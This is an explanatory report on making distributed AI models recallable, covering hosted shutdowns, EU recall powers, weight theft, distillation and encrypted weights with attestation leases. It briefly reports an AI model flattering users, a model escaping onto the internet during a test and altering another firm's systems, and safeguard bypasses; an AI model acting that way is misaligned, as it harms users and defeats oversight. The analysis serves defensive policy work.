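# Proposals to keep released or distributed AI models recallable

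## What a recall has to achieve

An AI model is recallable if somebody can end its use, or replace it with a corrected version, after other people have started using it. This depends mostly on where the model's weights are.

A model's weights are the numbers that hold what it learned in training. A fairly short program, of a kind anyone can download, uses them to turn a user's prompt into an answer. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they make a file of 810 gigabytes, which fits on a one-terabyte disk. Anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model.

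Developers offer their models in two main ways. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers. Users send it prompts through an API (a channel for one program to send requests to another) and receive answers but not the weights. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download and run. Private delivery falls between the two, with the developer installing a copy, sometimes encrypted, on a customer's own machines.

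*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) compares these arrangements from the user's side. The provider of an API can check who its users are, limit how much they use it and block any of them at any time. It can also change the model without notice. A person who runs the model locally can keep the same version for as long as they like without depending on anyone else, and the developer can see little or nothing of what they do. The paper counts the stable version as a benefit of local hosting and the lack of monitoring as a risk. For recall, the stable version is as much of a problem as the lack of monitoring. A hospital that has spent a year testing one version will want to keep it, even if the developer later regrets releasing it.

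The copy is permanent because it works as well as the original, does not wear out, and runs without contacting the developer. If the developer deletes the master file or publishes a warning, the copy stays the same.

The cost of hardware limits who can run a large model. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that in early 2025 the graphics processors needed to run a compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B cost about $200,000, and those for DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, cost $256,000. But people can rent such machines, and smaller models run on a personal computer. Storing a model also costs far less than running it, so someone who can't afford to run one today can keep the file until they can.

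### Why a developer would want a model back

Testing before release misses some problems. Months later, a model may prove able to do something dangerous, such as finding exploitable holes in widely used software, because users have built better tools around it or learned how to prompt it. It may have a hidden flaw such as a backdoor, a behaviour that somebody planted during training and that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. A safeguard may also fail if users find a wording that gets the model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Users who have the weights can also remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which is further training on new data that changes the weights.

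The remedy depends on the problem. A developer can often repair a failed safeguard, and then it wants every user to move to the new version and stop using the old one. When the problem is a dangerous ability, there may be nothing to repair, and the developer wants the model to stop running.

Four words describe what it might do, and people who write about AI policy often run them together.

- Withdrawal stops the supply. A developer takes down its download page, and everybody who already has the file keeps it.
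- Recall deals with the copies already in other people's hands. A company that installed a model at twenty banks has all twenty shut it down.
- An update supplies a new version. When a provider changes the model behind its API overnight, the update is also a recall, because the old version is gone. When a developer posts version 1.1 of an open-weight model beside version 1.0, it is only an offer.
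- Revocation cancels a permission, such as a decryption key, a chip licence or a legal licence. A developer might refuse a customer the key to an encrypted copy. That ends the use only if the customer cannot run the model without the key.

Revocation is a means by which a developer hopes to achieve recall. Even when a model is correctly described as "revocable", a buyer or regulator may still know very little about whether anyone can stop the model.

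### Recall in European law

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, defines both recall and withdrawal. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a recall is any measure meant to bring an AI system that deployers already have back to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. A withdrawal is any measure aiming to keep a system still in the supply chain from becoming available on the market.

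This language suits cars better than files, because a customer who sends back a file still has it. The definition also depends on a measure's aim, so a letter asking every user to delete a model would seem to count as a recall even if nobody obeyed it. It covers only systems that deployers have, a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. On a literal reading, it doesn't cover an enthusiast's copy on a home computer. Both definitions also concern an AI system, meaning something like a finished chatbot, and Article 3 has no matching definition for the model inside it.

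Yet the Commission can ask a company to recall a model. This power covers general-purpose models, which are broadly capable and which other firms build into their products, and it applies however the provider puts them on the market, including as open weights. The European Commission's *Article 93* page reproduces the text in force as at 27 July 2026, which allows three sorts of request where "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which set out the basic duties of such companies. It can ask for measures against a systemic risk at Union level, if its own evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about one. And it can ask the provider to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this third sort as the most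 extreme, although Article 93 attaches no further condition to it.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, may open a structured dialogue with the provider before any request. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with the Commission's request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

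The Commission could begin using these powers on 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments that took effect a few days earlier, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but left Article 93 and the two definitions unchanged. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. On 11 September, after a series of incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told journalists that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen quotes the remark in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) and judges an actual recall unlikely, though no longer unthinkable.

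The provider of a hosted model could carry out such a request by itself. The provider of an open-weight model could take down its own files and publish a notice, but would then depend on people it may not know about. Article 93 covers only requests to providers, so it gives the Commission no power over those people. It is unclear whether the Commission would accept a notice as compliance.

European legislators have met this difficulty in a narrower setting. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, including systems that lack adequate safeguards against it. If users get round those safeguards, a recital in the European Union's amending regulation requires the provider to take only corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and names open-source releases as an example. The legislators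 therefore accepted that a provider can correct less once it has given the system away. Article 93 contains no such allowance, but a legal order cannot create a technical means of recall if the developer did not build one.

### Six questions for a claim of recallability

The legal definition of a recall depends on what a measure aims to do, so a developer, customer or regulator who needs the recall to work has to ask for more than the definition requires. Six questions cover most of these further requirements.

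1. What share of the copies does the recall reach? A developer can count downloads from its own page, but not the copies that people made from those downloads, so any percentage rests on a guess about the total. The copies it misses can also multiply, since one file is enough to restart the supply.

2. How fast does it work? A provider can shut down a hosted model in minutes. Suppose instead that each copy runs on a 30-day lease, a permission that lapses unless the developer renews it. If the renewal dates fall evenly across the month, the average copy runs for another 15 days after the developer stops renewing, and the last one for 30. The time needed to reach the decision comes on top, including any dialogue with a regulator.

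3. Does it cover derivatives, the models that others have made from the weights by fine-tuning, merging or compression? DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on DeepSeek v3, and there are distilled versions of R1 which, as Solaiman and colleagues note, are small enough for a personal computer. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. A small model can learn from the large one's answers alone, without containing any of its weights, and then no lock on the original weights will affect it.

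4. Does it work on a holder who does not want it to? A request to delete the file plainly needs the holder's consent. So does a software check that the holder can edit out, though this is easier to overlook.

5. Can anyone undo it after a mistake? An alarm may be false, or an intruder may set off the recall. Unblocking an account takes moments. A customer who deleted a fine-tuned version at the developer's request may have lost months of work, and a developer who expects such losses will hesitate to order a recall at all.

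6. Who holds the switch? It may be the developer, a cloud company, a chip maker or a government, and anyone who can compel the holder of the switch has a share in it. Users found this out in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a case that Cornelißen cites to show how quickly a model can become unavailable.

Improving a recall scheme in one respect can make it worse in another. Short leases, for example, make a recall faster, but they also let a fault at the licensing service cut off every honest user within days.

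### Willing, careless and hostile holders

The fourth question needs the most care because holders differ so much. A holder is anyone with a copy of the weights, encrypted or not.

A willing holder will stop using the model once they know they should. A typical example is a bank with a compliance department and a support contract. It needs a reason for the recall and a notice it can verify, and it will usually want a replacement before it switches the model off.

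Careless holders don't object to the recall, but they do nothing about it. The contractor who installed the model may have left, or the copy may be inside an application whose owner doesn't know which model it contains. Notices fail here because nobody reads them. A lease works much better because use ends if the holder does nothing.

A hostile holder intends to keep using the model after a recall. Such holders can keep their copy offline, remove any checks, lie about having deleted it and pass it to others. Some are criminals or foreign intelligence services. Others are firms whose main product runs on the model, or people who believe no developer should be able to recall software on their machines. A firm that depends on the model may have been an exemplary customer until the recall, but that is weak evidence that it will comply when doing so would close its business.

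The reason for a recall determines which of these holders it must reach. If a model gives wrong drug doses, nearly all the harm comes from copies held by willing or careless holders, so a recall that reaches them prevents most of it. When the danger is that a model can help someone break into a power grid, the harm comes from hostile holders, and a recall that reaches everyone else may prevent very little of it. A recall that stops 99% of copies from running can therefore still fail if attackers hold the rest.

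### Where each proposal puts control

In every proposal for keeping a model recallable, the developer or an ally keeps something after the model has gone into use, but the proposals differ in what is kept.

| Proposal | Where control sits | What is supposed to end the use |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting the model | Server | The provider switches the model off |
| Encrypted weights for approved machines | Key | The key service stops releasing the decryption key |
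| Licensed chips | Chip | The chip stops or slows when no new licence arrives |
| Permission checks inside the model | Weights | The model fails to work properly without a valid permission |
| Training against modification | Weights | Nothing; the aim is to keep safeguards in place after release |
| Revocable licences | Contract | The developer ends the legal right to use the model and, if necessary, sues |

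## Keeping the weights on the developer's servers

A developer that only hosts its model has no copies to call back. To end the model's use, it stops answering requests.

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) named this arrangement and argued that a trained model is both information and a tool. It is a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and it can also perform tasks such as writing an essay or sorting social media posts by their politics. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. This takes two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from escaping those rules by altering the model or building their own version.

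A developer that shares a model's weights gives up the control it had while they stayed on its servers, and Shevlane doubted that it could keep any by holding back part of the model. Microsoft researchers, for example, worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they published it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could get nothing out of the model without that code, but once they found a substitute online, they had the whole chatbot.

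Shevlane's main example of structured access was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered to approved users through an API. OpenAI allowed some uses, banned others and judged the rest case by case, and it could change these rules later. It could also remove a single capability that turned out to be unsafe. Providers can now do this more precisely. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. A provider can retrain a classifier to withdraw one ability from every user while keeping the rest of the model in service.

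A developer that hosts its model must pay for the servers. Shevlane thought the cost might be too much for a university laboratory and suggested a shared hub that would host many developers' models. Hosting also does not suit a self-driving car, which has to keep working when it loses its internet connection.

### How a provider withdraws a hosted model

The provider first disables the model's endpoint, the network address where customers' programs send requests. Those requests then fail, and the model disappears from the provider's own apps. The weights remain on the provider's disks, so the provider can reverse this step.

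Many businesses buy access to a model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, so the developer must also make sure that each of these companies stops serving it. Requests may also come through other products, such as a sales tool that passes its users' questions to a model its buyers have never heard of. After the June 2026 withdrawal, the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to check whether a supplier could keep sending requests to a suspended model unless the companies intervened.

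Providers need to treat customers who have pinned a version separately. These customers' programs request a model by its exact version name instead of an alias such as "latest". The provider can point an alias at a different model without the customer changing anything, but a pinned program will fail when its version disappears unless the customer's engineers have given it a fallback. The provider could quietly send pinned requests to another model, but customers pin versions to prevent that. For example, a bank that had validated one model would be running a different one without knowing it.

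The provider will usually have an older model to offer as a replacement. An engineer may be able to switch a program to it in minutes, but Greenberg Traurig warned that internal validation procedures, promises to the customer's own clients or the rules of a regulated industry might require a review before the customer can use the replacement.

To restore the model, the provider follows the same steps in reverse, often for a few customers at a time. The restored model may differ from the withdrawn version, since the provider will normally have changed something to fix the original problem.

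### The shutdown of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, especially against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the directive came from the Commerce Department. It barred every foreign national from using either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

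The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic shut out Americans as well because a provider cannot see its users' nationality. It sees only an account, a means of payment and a network address. The address gives a rough location, which might have been enough if the order had covered only people abroad, but it cannot distinguish a Canadian engineer in Chicago from an American colleague. Business accounts make this harder, since one account may carry requests from thousands of employees or members of the public with whom the provider has never dealt. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it could be sure of excluding every foreigner only by excluding everyone.

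Kahn reported at 12:25 the next morning that the shutdown was complete, so it took at most about seven hours. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a stake in these results because it wanted Fable 5 back on sale. If the results are right, though, the recall removed very little danger, because anyone who wanted this particular help could get it elsewhere. Before ordering a recall, it is worth checking what else the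 same users could turn to.

Access returned in stages, starting on 26 June, when the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July and was due to return to cloud platforms later. Mythos 5 remained limited to government-approved US organisations, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Fable 5 had a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and it blocked harmless coding work more often than before.

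Technically, the recall worked about as well as a recall can. It reached every user of the service, including hostile ones, within hours, and Anthropic could undo it. The difficulty was who controlled it. Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow flaw. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models under a transparent process set out in statute. The letter it received gave no specific details of the danger. Kahn reported that some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic, which had earlier refused the Pentagon's contract terms.

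Shevlane had expected the complaint that structured access concentrates power. He replied that publishing a model gives each user the freedom to use it but no say in how others use it. He argued that governments or independent bodies should set standards for the developer's decisions so that the power is shared. In June a government overruled a developer, but it did so by letter rather than through a public standard.

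### A rollback the developer chose

OpenAI had withdrawn a model on its own initiative a year earlier. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI wrote the following week that the update had done well in tests before release, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

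By Sunday 27 April, users' reactions had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI's rollback took longer than Anthropic's shutdown but disrupted people far less. OpenAI had an earlier version of the same model that it knew worked, and ChatGPT's users got it without doing anything. Anthropic had no earlier Fable 5 to restore, so its customers had to move to a different model or wait. OpenAI also acted on its own evidence and chose when to act. Even so, the faulty version was in use for three or four days, and the rollback could not retract the advice that people had already taken from it.

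### Stolen weights and partners' copies

A developer can recall a hosted model only while it controls every copy of the weights. If somebody steals them, the developer is in much the same position as if it had published the model, except that it may not know about the theft.

In a 2024 report for the research institute RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues worked out what it would take to prevent the theft of model weights. The report distinguishes 38 routes of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company. The report also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker each should withstand. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes SL1 as protection against amateurs, SL3 against criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL5 against a state that has made the developer a priority target.

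Today's hosted models may not have the highest level of protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of detailed requirements meant to make that level achievable by 2028 or 2029. The requirements are meant to withstand an attack comparable to one by 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft calls for secure buildings, close vetting of staff, a network with no outside connections and a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At an illustrative limit of one megabyte per second, the 810-gigabyte file of Llama 3.1 405B would take more than nine days to get out, which gives the defenders time to notice.

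Thiergart and colleagues designed their isolated network for training models and using them inside the company, and their main case is a laboratory close to automating its own research. A commercial provider's customers need to connect to a hosted model from outside, which such a network doesn't allow. The strictest protection in the draft therefore suits models that a developer keeps to itself.

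Companies' own standards have been more modest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the security standard that Anthropic then applied to its more capable models. The standard covered threats from criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against theft by states.

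Switching off the hosted model after a theft may make matters worse. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief who has the weights could strip out the safeguards and redistribute the model at scale. The provider's shutdown would not affect the stolen copy, but it would take the model away from honest customers, including those using it to find and repair their own vulnerabilities.

Rivals may not need the weights if they learn how the developer made them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's approach to this sort of know-how. A person can pass some of it on in a brief conversation, and nobody can take it back afterwards.

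The developer may also have placed copies with partners. A cloud company that runs the model in its own data centres is normally under contract and willing to cooperate, so a recall should work there. But the developer then depends on that company to shut the model down promptly and guard the weights, and each additional site gives thieves another target. Keeping encrypted copies on customers' own premises adds many more sites.

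### Copies trained on the model's answers

Keeping the weights on a server does not prevent distillation, which means training another model on the hosted model's answers and requires no theft of weights. Laboratories often distil their own models, but in 2026 several American developers accused competitors of copying their models this way on a huge scale.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In September, a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The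 agencies said distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and had made their models significantly quicker and cheaper to build. The same month, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation. That is about nine times its February total for all three laboratories, although some of the increase may come from better detection.

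OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from 30 September, also reports a campaign, which it traces back to early July. It says the campaign aimed to extract the model's internal reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to users. The company linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that it gave no hard evidence.

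These accounts come from the companies that say they were victims and from their government, and both have reasons to stress the threat. Anthropic used its February findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China. It also counted exchanges, which is easier than measuring how much the other laboratories' models gained from them. The scale is still large enough that a developer planning a recall should expect someone to have saved its model's answers.

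Switching off the original model stops the supply of new answers, but a model already trained on earlier answers keeps working. Even a quick shutdown gives limited protection, because rivals can also move quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Fable 5 was available for three days before the June shutdown, so a rival that reacted as quickly could have collected about two days' worth of answers.

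The campaigns also show that providers have weak control over individual users. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. A provider can cut off all users far more reliably than it can cut off one determined customer, which is also why an order about foreigners led to a general shutdown.

The NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek used distillation to train its V3 and R1 models, whose weights anyone can download. If the agencies are right, abilities from hosted American models have already passed into open-weight models that no provider can switch off. Anthropic thinks distilled models are unlikely to retain the original models' safeguards.

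A distilled model learns only from the answers its makers collect, however, so a classifier that blocks the original model's dangerous answers also keeps them out of the training data. This protects narrow knowledge, such as a recipe for a weapon, better than it protects general skill. The February campaigns targeted coding and the use of software tools, skills that also make a model more useful for breaking into computers.

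### Hosted first, weights later

Developers who want to publish their weights eventually, but keep the power to withdraw the model for a while, can use staged release, in which access widens step by step. OpenAI published the smaller versions of GPT-2 first. Shevlane considered size a crude control, because the smaller versions were worse at nearly everything, not only at the things OpenAI feared. A developer can now host a model first and publish the weights of the same version later.

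Meta kept Muse Spark's weights on its own servers before releasing a version with open weights. Its earlier Llama models had open weights, but the first Muse Spark, announced on 8 April 2026 in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*, was proprietary. *Life After Llama* reported that this worried developers who had built projects on Llama. Version 1.2 appeared on 5 August as a hosted model priced per unit of use, according to *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026). On 15 October, Meta announced the release of the weights in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that Muse Spark Open is version 1.2 with additional safety training.

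A hosted period lets problems emerge while the developer can still act on them. During a cybersecurity test, version 1.1 of Meta's model got onto the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, nearly four weeks after it had opened the model to the public through its API (MacCarthy 2026, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). Meta was still hosting the model, so it could have changed or withdrawn it. If Meta had published the weights in July, people would already have had permanent copies by the time of the disclosure. MacCarthy argues that Meta's plan to publish version 1.2 was no reason to test it less rigorously than version 1.1.

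However, a hosted model runs behind the provider's monitoring and filters, so ten weeks without incident may show only that those external safeguards worked. People who download the weights can run the model without them. Meta evidently recognised this, since the extra training was meant to make the model harder to misuse without such safeguards. But that training also made the published version slightly different from the one customers had been using since August. Downloaders can also fine-tune the model further, in ways no hosted trial can fully anticipate.

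Ten weeks is also short compared with the months it can take users to discover what a model can do. The hosted period protects people only if the developer is willing to cancel the release of the weights because of what it learns. It helps to decide beforehand which findings would justify cancelling, and to let outsiders see the evidence. Meta said Muse Spark Open had met the release thresholds in its own safety framework, but it published the weights before the full evaluation report was available.

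Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October, has 816 billion weights, and Meta says that two Apple desktop computers can run it. At least seven other companies offered it through their own services on the first day. Meta had launched version 1.3 as a hosted model on 2 September (*Introducing Muse Spark 1.3*, 2026), and PyTorch notes that the two models share a base model. Meta can still withdraw version 1.3 from its servers, but anyone who downloaded Muse Spark Open will keep a closely related model.

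## Shipping encrypted weights that open only on approved machines

Some customers cannot use a hosted model. A bank may have to keep its clients' records inside its own buildings, and a defence ministry may have computers that never connect to the internet. Such customers need the model on their own machines, but the developer does not want to give them a file that will run indefinitely on any suitable hardware.

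A developer can try to satisfy both sides by shipping the weights encrypted and controlling the key. The customer can then store, copy or even leak the file without giving anyone a working model. But the weights must be decrypted to run the model, because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains, methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet practical for large models. The decryption therefore has to happen in the customer's building, on machines the customer owns, without the customer being able to read the weights.

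### Enclaves and remote attestation

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The administrator of an ordinary machine can read all of its memory, but the hardware stops even the operating system from reading an enclave's memory. The hardware also turns off the debugging tools that would let an engineer watch a program run inside the enclave. An enclave may hold one program or a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside a real one.

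Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of a language model's arithmetic and are separate from the main processor, so the protection has to cover both. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have had a confidential mode for this since the H100. The main processor decrypts the weights inside its enclave and re-encrypts them before sending them to the GPU, which decrypts them in its own protected memory.

The developer also needs to know that the enclave exists, because otherwise a customer could describe an ordinary machine as an enclave and collect the decryption key. Remote attestation lets the developer check this remotely, using a signed report from a chip that identifies the hardware and software running. As the machine starts, it calculates a fingerprint, known as a measurement, of each piece of software it loads. Changing even one line of a program changes its measurement. The chip then signs the measurements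 with a private key. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses this key into the silicon of its GPUs during manufacture, and no software can read it. The developer can check the signature against the manufacturer's records and compare the measurements with those of the software it approved.

A key broker is a service that automatically releases a decryption key, but only to a machine whose attestation passes a policy. The policy might require a particular version of the model-serving software, recent firmware and a GPU in confidential mode.

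### NVIDIA's reference design

In 2026 NVIDIA published a blueprint, last updated on 1 June, for running proprietary models on customers' own servers. The blueprint divides the work between the model's developer, the operator of the machines and the organisation whose data the model will process. A bank, for example, may be both the operator and the data owner. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* gives the sequence of steps for verifying a machine and releasing the decryption key.

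1. The developer builds and signs a software image for the virtual machine, encrypts the weights and writes the policy for releasing the key. It places the key and the policy in a key management service on the customer's premises.
2. The operator prepares the firmware, puts the GPUs into confidential mode and launches the developer's image.
3. A verifier, the program that will judge the evidence, sends the new virtual machine a fresh challenge. This is a random number that the verifier uses only once.
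4. Software inside the virtual machine collects signed evidence from the main processor and the GPU, together with the measurements of the image, and binds all of it to the challenge. A customer therefore cannot record a good report and replay it later from an unprotected machine.
5. The verifier compares the evidence with the expected values and the policy. It rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features, revoked certificates and GPUs in the wrong state.
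6. The key broker checks who is asking and what the verifier decided, then sends the key into the virtual machine over a secure channel.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory, and the service starts to accept requests.

The main processor's attestation evidence matters as much as the GPU's. A genuine GPU in confidential mode could be paired with a main processor that has no enclave, and the operator could then read the weights on their way to the GPU. Intel therefore warns that attesting the GPU alone does not give complete protection.

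The image contains little besides the model server and the programs that handle attestation and start-up. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* specifies that nobody can log in to it remotely. The operator can restart the virtual machine but cannot look inside. If the operator edits the server program to write the weights to a disk, the measurement changes and the broker withholds the key. An approved image with a flaw would still pass attestation, so the developer remains responsible for its own mistakes.

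The customer cannot read the weights, so it cannot fine-tune them unless the developer has built that function into the image. The developer therefore keeps control over derivatives made from the weights, which it would lose entirely with an open-weight release. It has less control over distillation than it would with a hosted model. NVIDIA promises customers that the developer will not see their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic found the distillation campaigns of early 2026 by examining traffic on its own service, which it could not do with a sealed model. A customer could save millions of answers and train another model on them without the developer noticing. Any filter against dangerous requests also has to be inside the image, where the developer cannot watch how people try to get past it.

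### What refusing the key does

NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists tests that an installation should pass before it goes into service. In one, the developer disables the model's key, and decryption is expected to fail "during boot or startup". NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* describes an emergency procedure that stops the release of keys.

Both measures take effect only when a machine tries to open the weights. A machine that has already opened them has the key and holds the readable weights in memory, so it does not need the broker again until it restarts. NVIDIA describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event", and a well-run server can go for months without restarting.

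The effect of a revocation depends on the holder. Willing holders will shut the machine down when the developer tells them to, but they would have done that without encryption. Careless holders' copies will stop at the next power cut or maintenance visit. Hostile holders can put off restarts and updates for as long as the hardware keeps working. Revocation at least stops them from spreading the model to more machines, because each new launch needs a key.

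Revoking a software version can be more useful than revoking the key. Suppose the developer discovers a way to bypass the model's filter and builds a new image with a better filter. It then replaces the old image's measurement in the policy with the new image's. From the next launch, only the new image can open the weights. A customer who wants to keep using the model after a restart has to accept the update, which an open-weight developer cannot require.

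The broker also lets the developer count copies more accurately than a download page could. Every launch requires a key, and the broker can record which machine received it. The encrypted files may have been copied anywhere, but unless someone has broken an enclave, only the recorded machines have opened them.

### Leases

To be able to recall a model from a machine that is already running, the developer has to give the machine a temporary lease instead of permanent permission. The broker sends an expiry time with the key, and the developer builds the image to enforce it. Before the lease ends, the virtual machine must answer a new challenge with new evidence and obtain another lease. If it doesn't get one, the software stops answering, erases the key and the weights from memory, and shuts down.

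The customer cannot remove this rule without changing the image's measurement, and the broker would then refuse to release the key. The customer might still try to set the machine's clock back, so the software needs a source of time that the machine's owner cannot set, such as a protected counter in the processor or signed messages from the broker.

NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* mentions attestation heartbeats among the signals operators should monitor. A heartbeat is a regular sign that a check is still working. Heartbeats act as a lease only if the model stops running when they stop, so a buyer or regulator who hears of "continuous attestation" should ask what happens after a missed heartbeat.

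The length of the lease determines how fast a developer can recall a model. Suppose leases last 24 hours, each customer renews just as the old lease runs out, and renewal times are spread evenly through the day. If the developer stops renewing leases, customers lose access after 12 hours on average, and those who renewed just before the cutoff keep it for almost 24.

A breakdown at the broker has the same effect as a decision to stop renewing. Customers begin to lose the model immediately, and all of them lose it if the outage lasts longer than a day.

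Customers can protect themselves against outages by renewing their leases early. If a lease lasts L hours and each customer renews every R hours, the time left on a lease is always between L − R and L hours, with an average of L − R/2. An outage shorter than L − R hours therefore interrupts no customers.

| Lease | Renewed every | Average time to stop | Longest time to stop | Outage that everyone survives |
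|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | None |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 18 hours | 24 hours | Up to 12 hours |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 23.5 hours | 24 hours | Up to 23 hours |
| 7 days | 1 day | 6.5 days | 7 days | Up to 6 days |

Renewing a 24-hour lease every hour nearly doubles the average time it takes to stop the model but doesn't change the longest time. A developer who fears a hostile holder should plan for the longest time, because that holder will use all of it. In that case, early renewal has almost no downside for the developer and prevents most outages for honest customers. If the model is giving wrong drug doses in hospitals, the average matters more, and the developer should also notify the hospitals, since most will switch the model off before their leases end.

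A lapsed lease is easy to restore. The developer resumes renewals without resending the weights, and customers relaunch the model.

### A key service in the customer's building

NVIDIA's blueprint puts the key service on the customer's premises, which weakens the developer's power to revoke access. The developer sets the policy for the key, but the customer controls the infrastructure and its availability. NVIDIA says the developer still "controls the encrypted model and the keys to decrypt the model". Its worked example uses products from Fortanix, a security company that offers them as an online service or for installation on premises.

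If the key service is sound, a customer cannot read the key or rewrite the policy. But the developer's order to disable the key has to reach the service through a network the customer controls. If the customer blocks the order, the service keeps applying the old policy, releasing the key to machines already running the model and to new ones that meet the same conditions. A customer might also restore a backup of the key service from before the revocation, unless the service can detect the rollback.

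If the broker instead runs on the developer's own servers, a customer who cuts the connection can no longer get the key. The customer can keep a running copy until the lease ends, but cannot launch another.

Customers have good reasons to want the broker service close by. A bank does not want its model to fail because of a fault on somebody else's network. A foreign government may want to avoid a repeat of June 2026, when an order from Washington ended access to Fable 5 within hours. If it runs the model locally so that nobody abroad can switch it off, a remote broker would bring that risk back.

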